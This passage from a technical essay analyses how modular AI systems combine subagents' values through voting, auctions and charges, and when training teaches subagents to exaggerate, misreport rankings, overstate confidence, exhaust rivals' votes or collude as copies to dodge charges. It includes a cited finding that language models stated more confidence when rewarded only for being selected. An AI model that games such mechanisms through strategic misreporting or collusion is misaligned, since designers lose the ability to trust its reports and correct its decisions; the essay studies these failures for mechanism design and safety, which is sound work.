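Forced lies can be fairly common when the cap covers relatively few decisions. If A happens to have a strong objection in 55 of the 100 decisions, it has to understate five of them. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, a participant with four possible sets of values must misreport in about 7% of decisions on average when there are 100 decisions, and about 0.7% when there are 10,000.

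The assumptions are hard to meet in a learning system. Participants report on the whole batch at once, but a robot faces its decisions one at a time, and later ones depend on what it did earlier. The designer also has to know how often each set of values really occurs. Estimating this from a subagent's past reports would give it a reason to exaggerate during the estimation period. A subagent's Q-values also change as training continues, so a correct quota may soon become wrong.

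A looser limit gives each participant a stock of votes that they can save for later. Jackson and Sonnenschein say that one such scheme, Casella's storable votes, prompted their own work. Storable votes suit decisions that arrive one at a time, and the designer doesn't need to know any frequencies.

### Nash voting

Nash voting, the competitive scheme that Ecoffet and Lehman tested, also gives each subagent a budget of votes. Each subagent represents one ethical theory, and all start an episode with the same budget. At every step, each subagent submits a positive or negative number for each action. The system multiplies these votes by the theory's credence, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. It then deducts a charge for the votes from each subagent's budget. If a subagent overspends, the system shrinks its votes to fit the remaining budget, and the subagent has nothing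 left for the rest of the episode. Unlike a charge on bids, this charge reduces only the subagent's later influence, not its reward.

Ecoffet and Lehman scale votes by credence, rather than budgets, because scaling budgets can reward splitting a theory in two. Suppose a vote of size $v$ costs $v^2$, and that utilitarianism has 60% credence and a budget of 0.6, while deontology has 40% and a budget of 0.4. Utilitarianism can buy a vote of $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$ and deontology one of $\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63$, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer instead splits deontology into two versions with 20% credence each, each version can buy a vote of $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$. Together they have 0.89 and win, although both favor the same action that deontology did before the split. Anyone who could install two copies of a module could increase its influence in the same way.

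Ecoffet and Lehman trained the subagents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each of the two subagents was a separate small network. The networks received the current credences and their remaining budget as inputs, so the designer could change the credences later without retraining. They trained each variant once, for 10 million steps. The number of people in the trolley's path, X, varied between 1 and 10. Every 500,000 steps, they mapped what the system would do for 300 credences and 300 values of X.

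In most of the experiments, a vote used up budget equal to its absolute size. If A and B each have a budget of 10 in the running example and A uses all of its budget on Left, Left gets 5.5. B can vote for Middle, against Left, or both, but each point narrows the gap between the two options by 0.45, or 4.5 in all, so Left stays ahead by 1. Any subagent with more than half the weight can force its favourite in a single vote this way.

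This explains both failures that Ecoffet and Lehman report. One is insensitivity to stakes. In the classic trolley problem, diverting the trolley into one person scores −1 under both theories, while doing nothing scores −X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology. As X rises from 2 to 10, the utilitarian subagent's stake rises from 1 to 9, while the deontological subagent's stays at 1. A sensible rule would therefore divert the trolley at lower credences in utilitarianism as X rises. In the experiment, the theory with the higher credence won whatever the value of X, because there was only one decision and so neither subagent had a reason to save votes.

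The other failure occurred in the three-option trolley problem, where the subagents did not compromise. The stronger subagent ignored the second-best option, just as A would ignore Middle here.

Adding a second decision partly restored sensitivity to stakes. Ecoffet and Lehman put two classic trolley problems in each episode, with a new random X for the second but no new votes. When the stakes in the first problem were low, subagents learned to save votes for the second, which was likely to matter more. The principle is the same as in linked decisions, but no theorem establishes how close the result comes to an efficient one. Nothing follows the second problem, so subagents again have no reason to save votes there.

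Hiding the opponent's theory led to occasional compromises. For this run, Ecoffet and Lehman invented a third theory that, like deontology, ranks doing nothing first, but ranks pushing the large man above diverting the trolley. During training, they assigned one of the three theories to each network at random, so neither could predict the other's theory. They then tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology.

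In a single vote, the stronger subagent can force its favourite without knowing anything about its opponent, so tailoring votes to a known opponent can't fully explain why subagents usually don't compromise. Knowing the opponent may matter more in the grid world, where the system needs several moves to reach the switch or the man, and a subagent has to guess where its opponent will use its votes. But training was unstable in this run, so some of the compromises could also come from subagents that hadn't finished learning.

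Quadratic costs also produced some compromises when the credences were close. Economists usually prefer these costs, under which doubling a vote quadruples its cost. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that the compromises were another result of unstable training, partly because the same costs led the system to lie to the guard without then pushing the man, which is bad by both theories. Another possible reason is that quadratic costs let a subagent cast more votes in total by spreading them over several actions. In a single vote among three actions, the stronger subagent has to defend its favourite against two others, while the weaker one can choose which of them to support. The stronger subagent then needs about 53.6% of the weight to be sure of winning, rather than just over 50%. Below that, a compromise could be part of a genuine equilibrium.

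Nash voting has advantages over variance voting. Adding the doomsday action did not change its choices, because subagents don't need to use votes against an action that no subagent supports. It also largely avoids the illusion of control, since each subagent's reward comes from what the whole system does.

Ecoffet and Lehman also raise a concern they didn't test, that a subagent might learn to create emergencies for its rivals so that they use up their votes. Subagent A could steer towards situations that would be disastrous by subagent B's goal, let B use its votes to avoid them, and then face no opposition on the decisions A cares about. This would leave B worse off and wouldn't show up as a false report.

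The most immediate problem is that training often fails to settle. For the unstable variants, Ecoffet and Lehman used the map that, in their subjective judgement, best represented the equilibrium, rather than the final one. When they made the contest more realistic by both putting several decisions in each episode and allowing a compromise in each decision, the map kept changing throughout training. They couldn't tell whether that version has a stable equilibrium, and without one a designer has no settled outcome by which to judge the rule.

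## Whether training makes subagents exaggerate

None of the remedies is necessary if training leaves a subagent's reports at their true values, which depends on what the training signal measures. Training moves a report towards the truth if the signal compares it with the rewards that follow. If the signal instead measures what the subagent gets from the joint decision, training favours whichever report improves that decision for the subagent, whether or not the report is honest.

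### Two training signals

Suppose the designer trains A to predict its own rewards. When the system takes action $a$ and A receives a reward $G$, training adjusts A's report $r_A(a)$ to reduce the squared error. The average adjustment is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[G]-r_A(a)=v_A(a)-r_A(a),$$

where $v_A(a)$ is the true value. This gradient vanishes when the report is true. If A reports 12 for Middle, training lowers the number towards 6, provided the system takes Middle often enough. A's weight and B's reports don't appear in the formula, so A gets no credit for winning.

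Now suppose that the designer trains A's report on what A gets from the joint decision. Let the system draw its action at random, with higher totals more likely, so that a small change in a report slightly changes the odds. The usual formula for this is the softmax:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{S(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{S(b)/T}},\qquad S(a)=w_A r_A(a)+w_B r_B(a).$$

The temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is, and at a low temperature the system nearly always takes the action with the highest total. A's expected value is $J_A=\sum_a P(a)\,v_A(a)$, and differentiating it gives

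$$\frac{\partial J_A}{\partial r_A(a)}=\frac{w_A}{T}\,P(a)\,\big[v_A(a)-J_A\big].$$

Training therefore raises A's report for every action worth more to A than the average outcome, and lowers it for every action worth less. The report enters the formula only through the probabilities, with no comparison to the true value, so the gradient at an honest report is usually not zero.

The table applies the formula to the running example with $T=1$, honest starting reports and a learning rate of 1.

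| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with honest reports | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| First change in A's report | +0.48 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| First change in B's report | −0.62 | +0.52 | +0.10 |
| Change in the weighted total, if both learn | −0.02 | +0.10 | −0.08 |

Middle is worth 6 to A, less than A's initial expected value of 6.68, so a gradient step lowers A's report for Middle. If B stays honest, three such steps take A's report from 10, 6, 0 to about 11.7, 5.0, −0.6, and Left becomes the most likely action. A has learned to overstate its favourite and understate the compromise through gradient ascent alone, without a model of B or any intention to mislead.

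### When both subagents learn

B exaggerates too, but in favour of Middle. B's expected value is 5.29, and Middle is worth 7 to it, so training raises its report for Middle much more than its report for Right. The combined effect, shown in the last row of the table, is that the compromise has become more likely even though both subagents' reports have moved away from the truth.

This is not a quirk of the first step. If both subagents learn at the same rate in small steps, the total for each action changes at a rate proportional to

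$$\frac{P(a)}{T}\Big[u(a)-\sum_b P(b)\,u(b)\Big],\qquad u(a)=\sum_j w_j^2\,v_j(a).$$

A single learner with reward $u$ would change its totals in the same way, and with exact gradients it would settle on the action with the highest $u$. Each weight appears squared because it scales both a subagent's effect on the decision and, through that effect, how strongly training changes the subagent's report. In the running example, $u$ is 3.03 for Left, 3.23 for Middle and 1.82 for Right, so the pair settles on Middle.

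The unlimited contest still has no Nash equilibrium. A could always gain by changing its report enough, but gradient ascent doesn't make large jumps, and the gradient shrinks as Left becomes unlikely, so the reports keep drifting from the truth more and more slowly.

This is unreliable because squaring the weights favours the stronger subagent. If Middle were worth 5.5 to B instead of 7, honest reports would still select Middle, by 5.78 to 5.5, but two learning subagents would gradually shift the choice to Left. The learning rates also matter, because each one multiplies its subagent's term in $u$. In the original example, Left wins once A learns a little over 17% faster than B. A designer who tunes the two learning rates separately, or who trains a new module against finished ones, may unintentionally determine which option wins.

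### Why a hard maximum hides the gain

Most of the combination rules in earlier sections take the action with the highest total. A's reward is then a step function of its reports. It stays at 6 until A's reports for Left and Middle differ by more than about 5.73, then jumps to 10. A's honest reports differ by 4, where the gradient is zero. A softmax at low temperature behaves almost the same way. At $T=0.1$, the gradient on A's report for Left is about 0.0016, roughly 290 times smaller than at $T=1$.

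So a method that differentiates through the combination rule finds no slope to follow, but many reinforcement learning methods don't need that slope. They draw each report at random around a current average, observe the reward, and make reports that preceded high rewards more likely. Suppose each of A's three numbers carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then about 11% of A's reports make Left win, and the average reward again has a slope, about +0.54 for A's Left number and −0.54 for its Middle number. With a standard deviation of 0.1, A would effectively never draw an exaggeration large enough to make Left win.

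A learner that picks its report from a fixed list finds the gain as soon as it tries 10, 0, 0. Selection among many copies finds it if one copy happens to exaggerate past the threshold. The gain is also easier to find when the decisions vary. If B's value for Middle sometimes drops to 5, the honest totals nearly tie, so a tiny misreport is enough for A to win. A network that uses the same parameters in every situation may then also exaggerate in decisions where the margin is wider.

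### Bidding without a price

The most direct evidence comes from Shabadi and Mallik's Cat Feeder game, in which policies bid for control of a robot. The highest bid wins outright, so each policy's reward has the same kind of step. But each policy draws its bids at random from a few levels, and PPO adjusts the probability of each level based on the rewards that follow.

Shabadi and Mallik varied the charge on bids. With no charge, all the policies overbid and the score fell, since a higher bid never hurts a policy that would gain even slightly from being in control. If all eight policies reach the highest bid, every auction is a tie and the system picks a policy at random. When the charge was too large, the policies bid very little, and if they all bid zero, the choice is again random. A separate run with only one permitted bid level, where bids can't carry any information, also performed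 poorly.

This comes close to meeting the first section's test for strategic reports, because the goals stayed the same and only the incentive changed. Ordinary overestimation seems an unlikely explanation, since it would not obviously disappear when bids are penalized. The pressure to bid high also appeared in the Atari game Air-raid, where the policies chose the highest bid most often despite the penalty. Shabadi and Mallik attribute this to the constant stream of enemy ships, which gives each policy an incentive to take control.

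Even a small charge can change what the policies learn. In Cat Feeder, the charge for the maximum bid was only 0.6. But an episode of 2,000 steps contains 400 auctions, so a policy that always bid the maximum under all-pay would lose 240 in total, before discounting. The all-pay policies mostly made low bids, while the winner-pays policies spread their bids more evenly.

The result is limited evidence about separate subagents because all the policies had the same kind of goal and shared one network, so an update that raised one policy's bids could raise the others' too. The overbidding result also comes from a single game. Shabadi and Mallik needed very large batches and unusually small updates to get the policies to settle.

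The auctions were also compared with Deep W-learning, in which each policy has a second network that produces its urgency scores. This network is fitted to predict an error signal from the policy's own value estimates at times when another policy is acting. It gets no reward for winning, so training does not push it to exaggerate. Deep W-learning still did far worse than the auctions in all three games. Shabadi and Mallik attribute this to the error signal, which is small and similar for every policy when tasks are long and the goals are alike.

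Chang and colleagues ran a market experiment with four actions worth 0.2 to 0.8. In the version without payments, each agent earned something by winning and nothing by losing, so the agent for the worst action had the same reason to bid high as the agent for the best one. If all four bid the maximum, the system earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.8. As the theory predicts, bids in this version were further from the true values than bids in the society with duplicates. But that distance alone doesn't establish exaggeration, because bids were also further off when agents paid their own bids, which gave them a reason to bid too low.

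Ecoffet and Lehman's tactical votes under Nash voting, by contrast, came from subagents with genuinely different goals and separate networks.

### Learning to manipulate a vote

Overbidding is easy to learn when bids carry no penalty, because a higher bid never hurts the bidder. Misreporting a ranking is harder to learn, since the best false ranking depends on how the others vote. To measure how hard, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 small neural networks to misreport rankings. They tested 26 network sizes under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

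Each network voted for one voter while the others voted honestly. It received that voter's utilities and one of six kinds of partial information about the electorate, such as the number of first-place votes for each candidate or the winner under honest voting. It then chose from all possible rankings of the candidates (720 with six candidates), including the honest one. Holliday and colleagues measured the gain over honest voting as a fraction of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates.

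They used three ways of generating elections. In two of them, large enough networks learned to profit under all eight rules just from knowing which candidate would win each head-to-head contest. The size of the profit varied greatly between rules:

- Borda was highly manipulable, and fairly small networks could exploit it. Black's rule, which elects the candidate who beats every other head to head and uses Borda if there isn't one, inherited some of the problem.
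- Instant Runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, resisted the networks well. A voter who knew every ballot could exploit it much more.
- Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Split Cycle looks for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, discards the narrowest victory in each, and elects whoever remains undefeated.

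The third way places voters and candidates at random on a plane, and voters prefer candidates near them. Here even the best networks couldn't gain by voting dishonestly under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Some of them did worse than an honest voter would have.

The information a manipulator needs also depends on the voting rule. Under Instant Runoff, networks given only the winner under honest voting gained 30–40% as much as a voter with full information. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, networks with the same information gained almost nothing or lost. With more candidates, a fully informed voter gained more by lying, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain.

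Networks learned to gain on average by lying under Nanson's rule, in the two kinds of election where the other rules were also vulnerable. They did so even though deciding whether a voter can get a chosen candidate elected under the rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A learner only needs a lie that helps often enough, so it can ignore the hard cases.

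These networks had more help than a subagent would normally get, because Holliday and colleagues calculated the best rankings for each training election from the full ballots, then trained the networks to choose one of them. The results show that a small network can represent a profitable lie and apply it with partial information, but not that a subagent would find the lie from rewards alone. Holliday and colleagues plan a reinforcement learning version, and leave open what happens when every voter strategizes.

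The ranking of the rules is hard to apply to A and B. A has 0.55 of the weight, so its favourite beats every other option head to head, and Minimax and Split Cycle always choose it. Under these two rules neither subagent can gain by lying, but only because B has no influence. Borda gives B some influence, so B could get Middle instead of Left by falsely ranking Middle first.

### Stated confidence and scaled updates

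Some systems ask several language models the same question and use the answer given with the highest confidence. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 90%. If their confidence matches their accuracy, the system uses the second model's answer and is right 90% of the time. If both models are overconfident, at 75% and 97%, the system is just as accurate because the second model's confidence is still higher.

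Now suppose training rewards each model whenever the system follows it. Both learn to state 100%, so the system has to choose between them at random, and its accuracy falls to 75%. If training instead rewards both models whenever the system's answer is right, the weaker model gains nothing by stating higher confidence than the stronger one.

A high stated confidence therefore doesn't show which process produced it. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, models stated more confidence when they were rewarded only for being selected than in a neutral repetition. Plain overconfidence would appear in both, so the difference was a response to the reward. But the experiment applied the reward rule to models that were already trained, and did not train them under it. It shows that the models can exaggerate for gain, but is weaker evidence about whether training an ensemble would teach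 its members to exaggerate.

Federated learning allows similar exaggeration, although participants don't state any values. In this method, many participants each train a copy of a shared model on their own data, and a server averages the changes they send back. For example, a model might have a single parameter, now at 5, and three participants whose data favour 2, 3 and 10. Their honest updates are −3, −2 and +5, which average to zero, so the parameter stays at 5. If the first participant sends −12 instead of −3, the average becomes −3 and the parameter moves to 2, where that participant wants it. This works like the dial in the previous section, except that participants submit changes instead of settings, and limiting the size of each update has the same effect as limiting the range of the dial.

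Ordinary federated training doesn't teach a participant's software to exaggerate, because it fits each update to local data and doesn't reward the update's effect on the average. A participant who multiplies an update by four normally does so on purpose. The averaging rule is vulnerable to exaggeration whether it is learned or deliberate, but a deliberate attack is not evidence that training produces exaggeration by itself.

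### Ensembles trained on one loss

In many ensembles, the designer trains every part on the same loss, so the parts are not subagents in the sense used here. The gradient formula still applies, but all the parts share the same value, so none can gain while another loses.

Suppose A and B in the running example are both rewarded with the weighted total of their true values, which is 5.5 for Left, 6.45 for Middle and 4.05 for Right. If both start with honest reports, A's first training step raises its report for Middle by 0.15 and lowers its report for Left by 0.08. A's reports again move away from the actions' values under its original goal, but this time the change favours Middle, the compromise. A designer who later read A's reports as its values under that goal would be misled, even though neither subagent had acted strategically.

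A small private reward can bring the conflict back. Suppose a fraction $\lambda$ of A's reward comes from its own goal and the rest from the shared total. Left is worth 4 more than Middle by A's own goal and 0.95 less by the shared total, so A benefits from forcing Left whenever $4\lambda>0.95(1-\lambda)$, or when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.19. Bonuses that designers add to help individual parts learn could create an incentive to exaggerate, even if the shared total makes up four fifths of the reward.

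### Larger systems

The experiments with clear results used small networks. The Cat Feeder policies had four layers of 128 units, and each voting network handled elections of one fixed size. A subagent in a larger system may be better able to exploit the combination rule, but a long task can make the reward for doing so hard to detect.

A small gain can take many episodes to find. Suppose one report in a long episode decides between Middle and Left, whose rewards for A differ by 4, and the rest of the episode makes A's total reward vary with a standard deviation of 100. If 11% of A's noisy reports make Left win, A needs about 25,000 episodes before the difference in its average reward between the two outcomes is twice the standard error. That is a lot for a physical robot but not for a simulation. Shabadi and Mallik trained their Cat Feeder policies on about 419 million steps, enough for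 more than 200,000 full-length episodes.

The test from the first section, changing a subagent's weight and retraining it, would also be practical in a larger system. The gradient formula predicts the result for a strategic subagent. In the softmax version of the running example, raising A's weight from 0.55 to 0.95 cuts the first change in its report for Left from 0.48 to 0.11, because at the higher weight A gets Left about 97% of the time even without changing its report.

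## Whether honest reporting is the right aim

If training produces exaggeration, the designer still has to decide whether to prevent it. Rules that make honesty optimal often give up the compromise between subagents, while charges and forecasting schemes require information that the designer may not have. These drawbacks are worth accepting only if honest reports lead to better decisions.

### The case for coalitional agency

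Honesty is central to *coalitional agency*, a proposed theory in which every agent is a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, and each subagent is a coalition of smaller ones. Supporters hope to use it to describe parts of a mind, people, companies and countries in the same terms.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if several agents that maximize expected utility merge into one that does the same, the new agent must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Supporters of coalitional agency find this too rigid. Suppose A and B share ten hours of computing time, and each values every hour it gets equally. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the merged agent gives A all ten hours. With equal weights, it is indifferent among all the ways to split them, so a trivial side benefit could lead it to give all ten to either one. No weights make it prefer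 an even split. A and B could toss a coin for the time, but the loser would have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

A weighted sum also requires the subagents' true utilities. If the only way to learn these is to ask, each subagent may gain by lying. Supporters therefore want subagents to agree on a procedure that is in each one's best interest to follow. The subagents could divide up the kinds of decisions among themselves, draw lots, or vote between two options at a time. Bargaining over procedures is easier than bargaining over outcomes, because nobody can foresee every situation.

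A favourite example is cake-cutting, where one side cuts and the other chooses, but it isn't fully strategyproof. Suppose A cuts a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. A likes both equally, and B wants only chocolate. If A knows B's preference, it can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. B takes the first piece, and A gets about three quarters of the cake by its own measure. The procedure guarantees that each side can secure half, which is weaker than making honesty optimal.

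For a whole agent, supporters suggest combining beliefs with markets, plans with auctions and goals with votes. If a system weights forecasts by their stated confidence, subagents have a reason to overstate it. In a prediction market, they instead buy shares in outcomes they think are underpriced and sell shares in those they think are overpriced, so a false price gives others a chance to profit. (A may still accept a loss in the market if moving a price makes the system choose Left.)

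Picking the plan with the highest stated value rewards overestimates, so the proposal makes subagents bid for control and pay for it, as in bounded inductive rationality. It uses an auction because a subagent that wants a complex plan to succeed needs control over the whole plan, whereas a forecaster can profit from predicting any one part. Supporters argue that a rational subagent won't bid more than the reward it expects. One objection is that a subagent might overbid now to mislead its rivals and profit later.

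No later event can show which goals were right, so the proposal chooses goals by random ballot. It then scores a plan by how closely its results match the ballot's probabilities. In the running example, the ballots never pick Middle, so a plan that leads to it would get the worst possible score, although A and B both prefer Middle to the lottery. Supporters expect bargaining to produce such compromises, but they concede that it also encourages subagents to open with extreme demands.

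Differing beliefs provide better support for the theory. Suppose A is 90% sure that tomorrow will be wet and B is 90% sure that it will be dry. If A decides when it is wet and B decides when it is dry, each expects a 90% chance of deciding. A fixed lottery can't give both of them a 90% chance. Agents that disagree about the future can therefore both expect to gain by betting their influence on their predictions, much as traders do in a market.

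Supporters call the theory tentative. They have not proved that bargaining agents would choose this combination of markets, auctions and votes, and they expect honest procedures to be hard to design and reason about.

### Objections and replies

Critics ask why two agents would accept a deal if another deal is better for both. The deals that can't be improved in this way are, broadly, those that maximize some weighted sum, although the agents may first have to toss a coin to choose the weights. In the running example, another deal is better for both agents than the random ballot.

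Supporters reply that the agents may be unable to build the ideal joint agent. If B gives A control on condition that A counts B's interests, nothing forces A to keep counting them. Democracies accept some inefficiency to avoid this problem. The reply works for agents that have to trust each other, but it is weaker for a learning system, where the designer can set the weight given to each subagent's interests and enforce it.

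Critics also object to the computing-time example, because a subagent that values every hour equally should be willing to gamble. Suppose the budget is 12, and an hour costs 1 for one subagent and 2 for the other, with equal chances of being the cheaper one. Splitting the budget equally gives them 6 hours and 3 hours, so each expects 4.5. Spending it all on the cheaper one gives that subagent 12 hours and the other none, so each expects 6. Supporters answer that each subagent would have a reason to misstate its costs while bargaining, and that the one that got nothing would want to leave. An outsider could also divert the whole budget by offering cheap hours to only one of them.

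Advanced agents might be able to avoid lying by letting each other inspect their internals. Supporters doubt that this would work for a neural network whose goals nobody can read. An agent could also change its goals to match its lie. If A's author sets its rewards to 10, 0, 0, A reports them honestly and Left wins, and A would pass even a perfect test for honesty.

Because of the revelation principle, requiring honesty can also fail to improve decisions. In the capped contest, the designer could add a device that takes A's honest report and submits 10 for A's favourite and 0 for everything else. The rule would then be strategyproof, because the system would always take A's favourite, but the decision would be just as bad as before.

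Other critics worry that competition among subagents could make a powerful system's aims less stable, and so harder for designers concerned with safety to predict. No rival theory of limited agents clearly solves this problem either. Some also question whether subagents are separate enough to need voting or auctions, since they may share components and succeed or fail together. Supporters accept that subagents overlap, and suggest that voting and bargaining help determine which shared components the agent uses.

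### Honest answers to the wrong question

A subagent can report exactly what it expects and still mislead the system if its expectations are wrong. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with externality charges. A factory makes one unit of a product at each of two steps, and a unit spoils if nobody uses it immediately. Three agents each want one unit, which is worth 100 to the first, 80 to the second and 60 to the third. The first two are at the factory, but the third won't arrive until the second step.

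Each agent reports its *self-rational Q-values*, which assume that it will control all later actions. This assumption is the illusion of control that also affects local Q-learning. Every agent expects to get the second unit if it doesn't get the first, so it reports the same value no matter who gets the first.

| First unit goes to | Self-rational reports (total) | Repaired reports (total) | Value actually produced |
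|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 100, 80, 60 (240) | 100, 20, 0 (120) | 180 |
| Second agent | 100, 80, 60 (240) | 40, 80, 0 (120) | 180 |
| Third agent | 100, 80, 60 (240) | 20, 0, 0 (20) | 100 |

The self-rational totals are tied, so the system chooses at random. One time in three, it gives the first unit to the third agent, who isn't there to use it. The first agent then takes the second unit, and the second agent gets nothing.

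The charges don't even make honesty optimal here. If the second agent raises its report for getting the first unit from 80 to 81, it wins the tie and is charged nothing, because the others have reported that they don't care who goes first. It gains 80, compared with an average of about 33 from honest reports.

The repair is to work backwards from the second step. If the first agent gets the first unit, the second agent will win the next one. The second agent values that unit at 80 but will pay 60 for keeping it from the third agent, so its repaired report for this option is 20. Once all the agents calculate their values this way, the system never wastes the first unit. Whoever gets it pays 60, so the first agent nets 40 and the second nets 20, whichever of them goes first.

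An agent's report should account for the charges it expects from later decisions, but not the charge for the current one. Predicting the joint decisions while ignoring later charges would prevent the waste, but the second agent would still net 80 by going first and only 20 by going second, so it would still have an incentive to influence the tie.

Mixing these up can also lead to a bad decision. In another example, only one agent can enter a tunnel to collect a treasure, which is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. Both report honestly, but the first subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports its net gain of 10, while the second ignores payments and reports the treasure's full value of 90. The second agent therefore wins.

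The repaired values make honesty best for each agent if all the others are honest, a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. The agents must also know how the environment works and be able to predict each other's reports. An agent that has to learn these things can still submit a misleading report without intending to exaggerate.

### When honest values have no common scale

Honest and accurate values may still be impossible to compare. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that the modules of a realistic agent often have conflicting goals, and used voting theory to show that no ideal rule can combine them. Simpkins and Isbell restate the result with five conditions:

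- The rule works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers the same action, the rule selects it.
- The choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one module's Q-values by a positive constant doesn't change the choice.
- No module always gets its way.

They state that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more actions. This is a version of Arrow's theorem and applies even if every module is honest. The plain weighted sum fails the fourth condition, and variance voting fails the third.

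As restated, the fourth condition is slightly too weak. If no value is negative, a designer can multiply the modules' values for each action and choose the action with the largest product. This rule satisfies the last four conditions. In the running example, the products are 0, 42 and 0, so Middle wins, whatever units A and B use. The impossibility holds only if the choice must also stay the same when we add a constant to one module's values. The product rule fails this requirement, because adding 100 to all of B's values makes Left win, with 1,000 to Middle's 642. A module's values could easily include such a constant, for example from a fixed bonus for every step.

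Bhat and colleagues proposed a "benevolent dictator", a module that decides among the others, but didn't specify how it should work. Arbi-Q, the arbitrator that Simpkins and Isbell trained for their rabbit, fills this role. Its reward was 1 when the rabbit ate, 0 when the rabbit met the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. This reward set the tradeoff between food and safety, so the two modules' rewards no longer needed a common scale.

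The arbitrator may remove much of the benefit of splitting the learner. If it has to see the rabbit, food and wolf together, it faces all 15,625 situations. With two modules to choose from, it has to learn 31,250 values, still half the 62,500 that a single learner would need for the rabbit's four moves.

*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) introduces GRACIAS, an arbitrator that, unlike Arbi-Q, can choose compromises. In each situation, it gives every module a weight between 0 and 1, adds up the weighted Q-values and takes the action with the highest total. It learns the weights from a separate reward for the whole system. In the running example, Middle has the highest total if A's share of the weight is between 0.25 and about 0.64, so GRACIAS can learn to choose it from a suitable reward.

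Gupta and colleagues tested GRACIAS on a rabbit world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs for each method. When the modules' rewards were on mismatched scales, GRACIAS learned better policies than Arbi-Q or a plain sum. A single learner eventually did about as well, but took longer. Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose scales on which the plain sum performed badly, so this comparison shows that the sum can fail but doesn't measure how often. With better-matched scales, the plain sum did well in the first two tests but failed in Qbert. They think it failed there because a module's importance varied from one situation to another.

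The modules' values in these experiments were inaccurate because Q-learning made them subject to the illusion of control, but the arbitrator still learned weights that worked. If the designer can reward the final decision directly, accurate reports may be unnecessary.

If a module exaggerates the scale of its report, the arbitrator can correct for this by reducing that module's weight. But if A reports 10, 0, 0, no weights can make Middle win, because A's report no longer supports Middle and B's report favours Right. The designer also has to write the arbitrator's reward, and so has to decide in advance how much each goal counts, as with the decision auction.

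### Subagents that act together

Externality charges make honesty optimal for each subagent acting alone, but two subagents can sometimes avoid the charges by exaggerating together. Suppose B in the running example has an exact copy, also with weight 0.45. The honest weighted totals are 5.5 for Left, 9.6 for Middle and 8.1 for Right. Middle wins, and neither copy incurs a charge, because Middle would still win if either one were removed.

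| Reports for Right, in weighted units | Winner | Value to first copy | First copy's charge | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 4.05 (honest) | Middle | 3.15 | 0 | 3.15 |
| First reports 20, second reports 4.05 | Right | 4.05 | 2.40 | 1.65 |
| Both report 20 | Right | 4.05 | 0 | **4.05** |

A copy doesn't benefit from exaggerating alone. When both copies exaggerate, Right would still win if either one were removed, so the rule attributes no loss to either. A loses 3.30 in value, and the total drops from 9.6 to 8.1.

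The arrangement is also stable. If one copy goes back to reporting honestly, Right still wins and that copy still pays nothing, so it does no better. Duplicates helped prevent bubbles in Chang and colleagues' markets, but here they make it easier to avoid charges. Copies that share a network may be especially likely to learn this arrangement, because any update to one also changes the other.

Limiting each subagent's unweighted reports to between 0 and 10 narrowly prevents this for two copies. If both report 0, 0, 10, each is charged 1 and nets 3.05, less than the 3.15 it gets by reporting honestly. With three copies, the same reports make Right win without any charge, and each copy again nets 4.05.

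*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* adapts a scheme called the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, which it describes as collusion-proof. The designer first predicts what each subagent would get if everyone were honest. A subagent whose report changes another's predicted value then pays for any loss and receives any gain. In the example with two copies, they would pay A 3.3 for switching to Right. That would leave them with 8.1 − 3.3 = 4.8 between them, compared with 6.3 from honest reports.

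More generally, the scheme guarantees every honest subagent its predicted value on average, whatever the others do. These guarantees add up to the best possible total, so a group can't gain at the expense of honest outsiders. But the designer must know the environment, or have learned a good model of it, and be able to predict the subagents' honest values. In a one-off decision like this one, such a designer could choose Middle directly.

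Copies can also gain influence under a quadratic vote budget, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's case for not scaling budgets by credence. If a subagent with budget $b$ splits into $n$ equal parts, their combined vote is

$$n\sqrt{\frac{b}{n}}=\sqrt{nb}.$$

With budgets of 0.55 and 0.45, A's vote is 0.74 and B's is 0.67. B can overtake A by splitting in two, which raises its total to 0.95. A can then split in two and reach 1.05, and B can split in three and reach 1.16. The number of copies can keep rising, much as the size of the reports did in the original unlimited contest.

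Ecoffet and Lehman solved this by keeping budgets equal and scaling votes by weight instead. If B splits into two halves with weights of 0.225 each, together they have the same effect as one subagent with a weight of 0.45 casting the average of their votes. That average always fits within the budget, so B gains nothing by splitting. But the designer has to recognize the halves as parts of B and divide its weight between them. If a programmer installs a slightly altered copy of B as a new module, the copy might receive its own full weight of 0.45.

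This solution also doesn't stop separate subagents from trading votes. Suppose two subagents with equal weights and budgets of 1 care about different decisions. Without a trade, each can cast a vote of 1 on the decision it cares about. If each instead casts a vote of 0.71 on both decisions, they use the same budgets but get a combined vote of 1.41 on each. Either could get 1.71 on its own decision by using its whole budget there while the other keeps to the deal, so such trades will probably last only if something holds the subagents to them, such as shared training or a common author.
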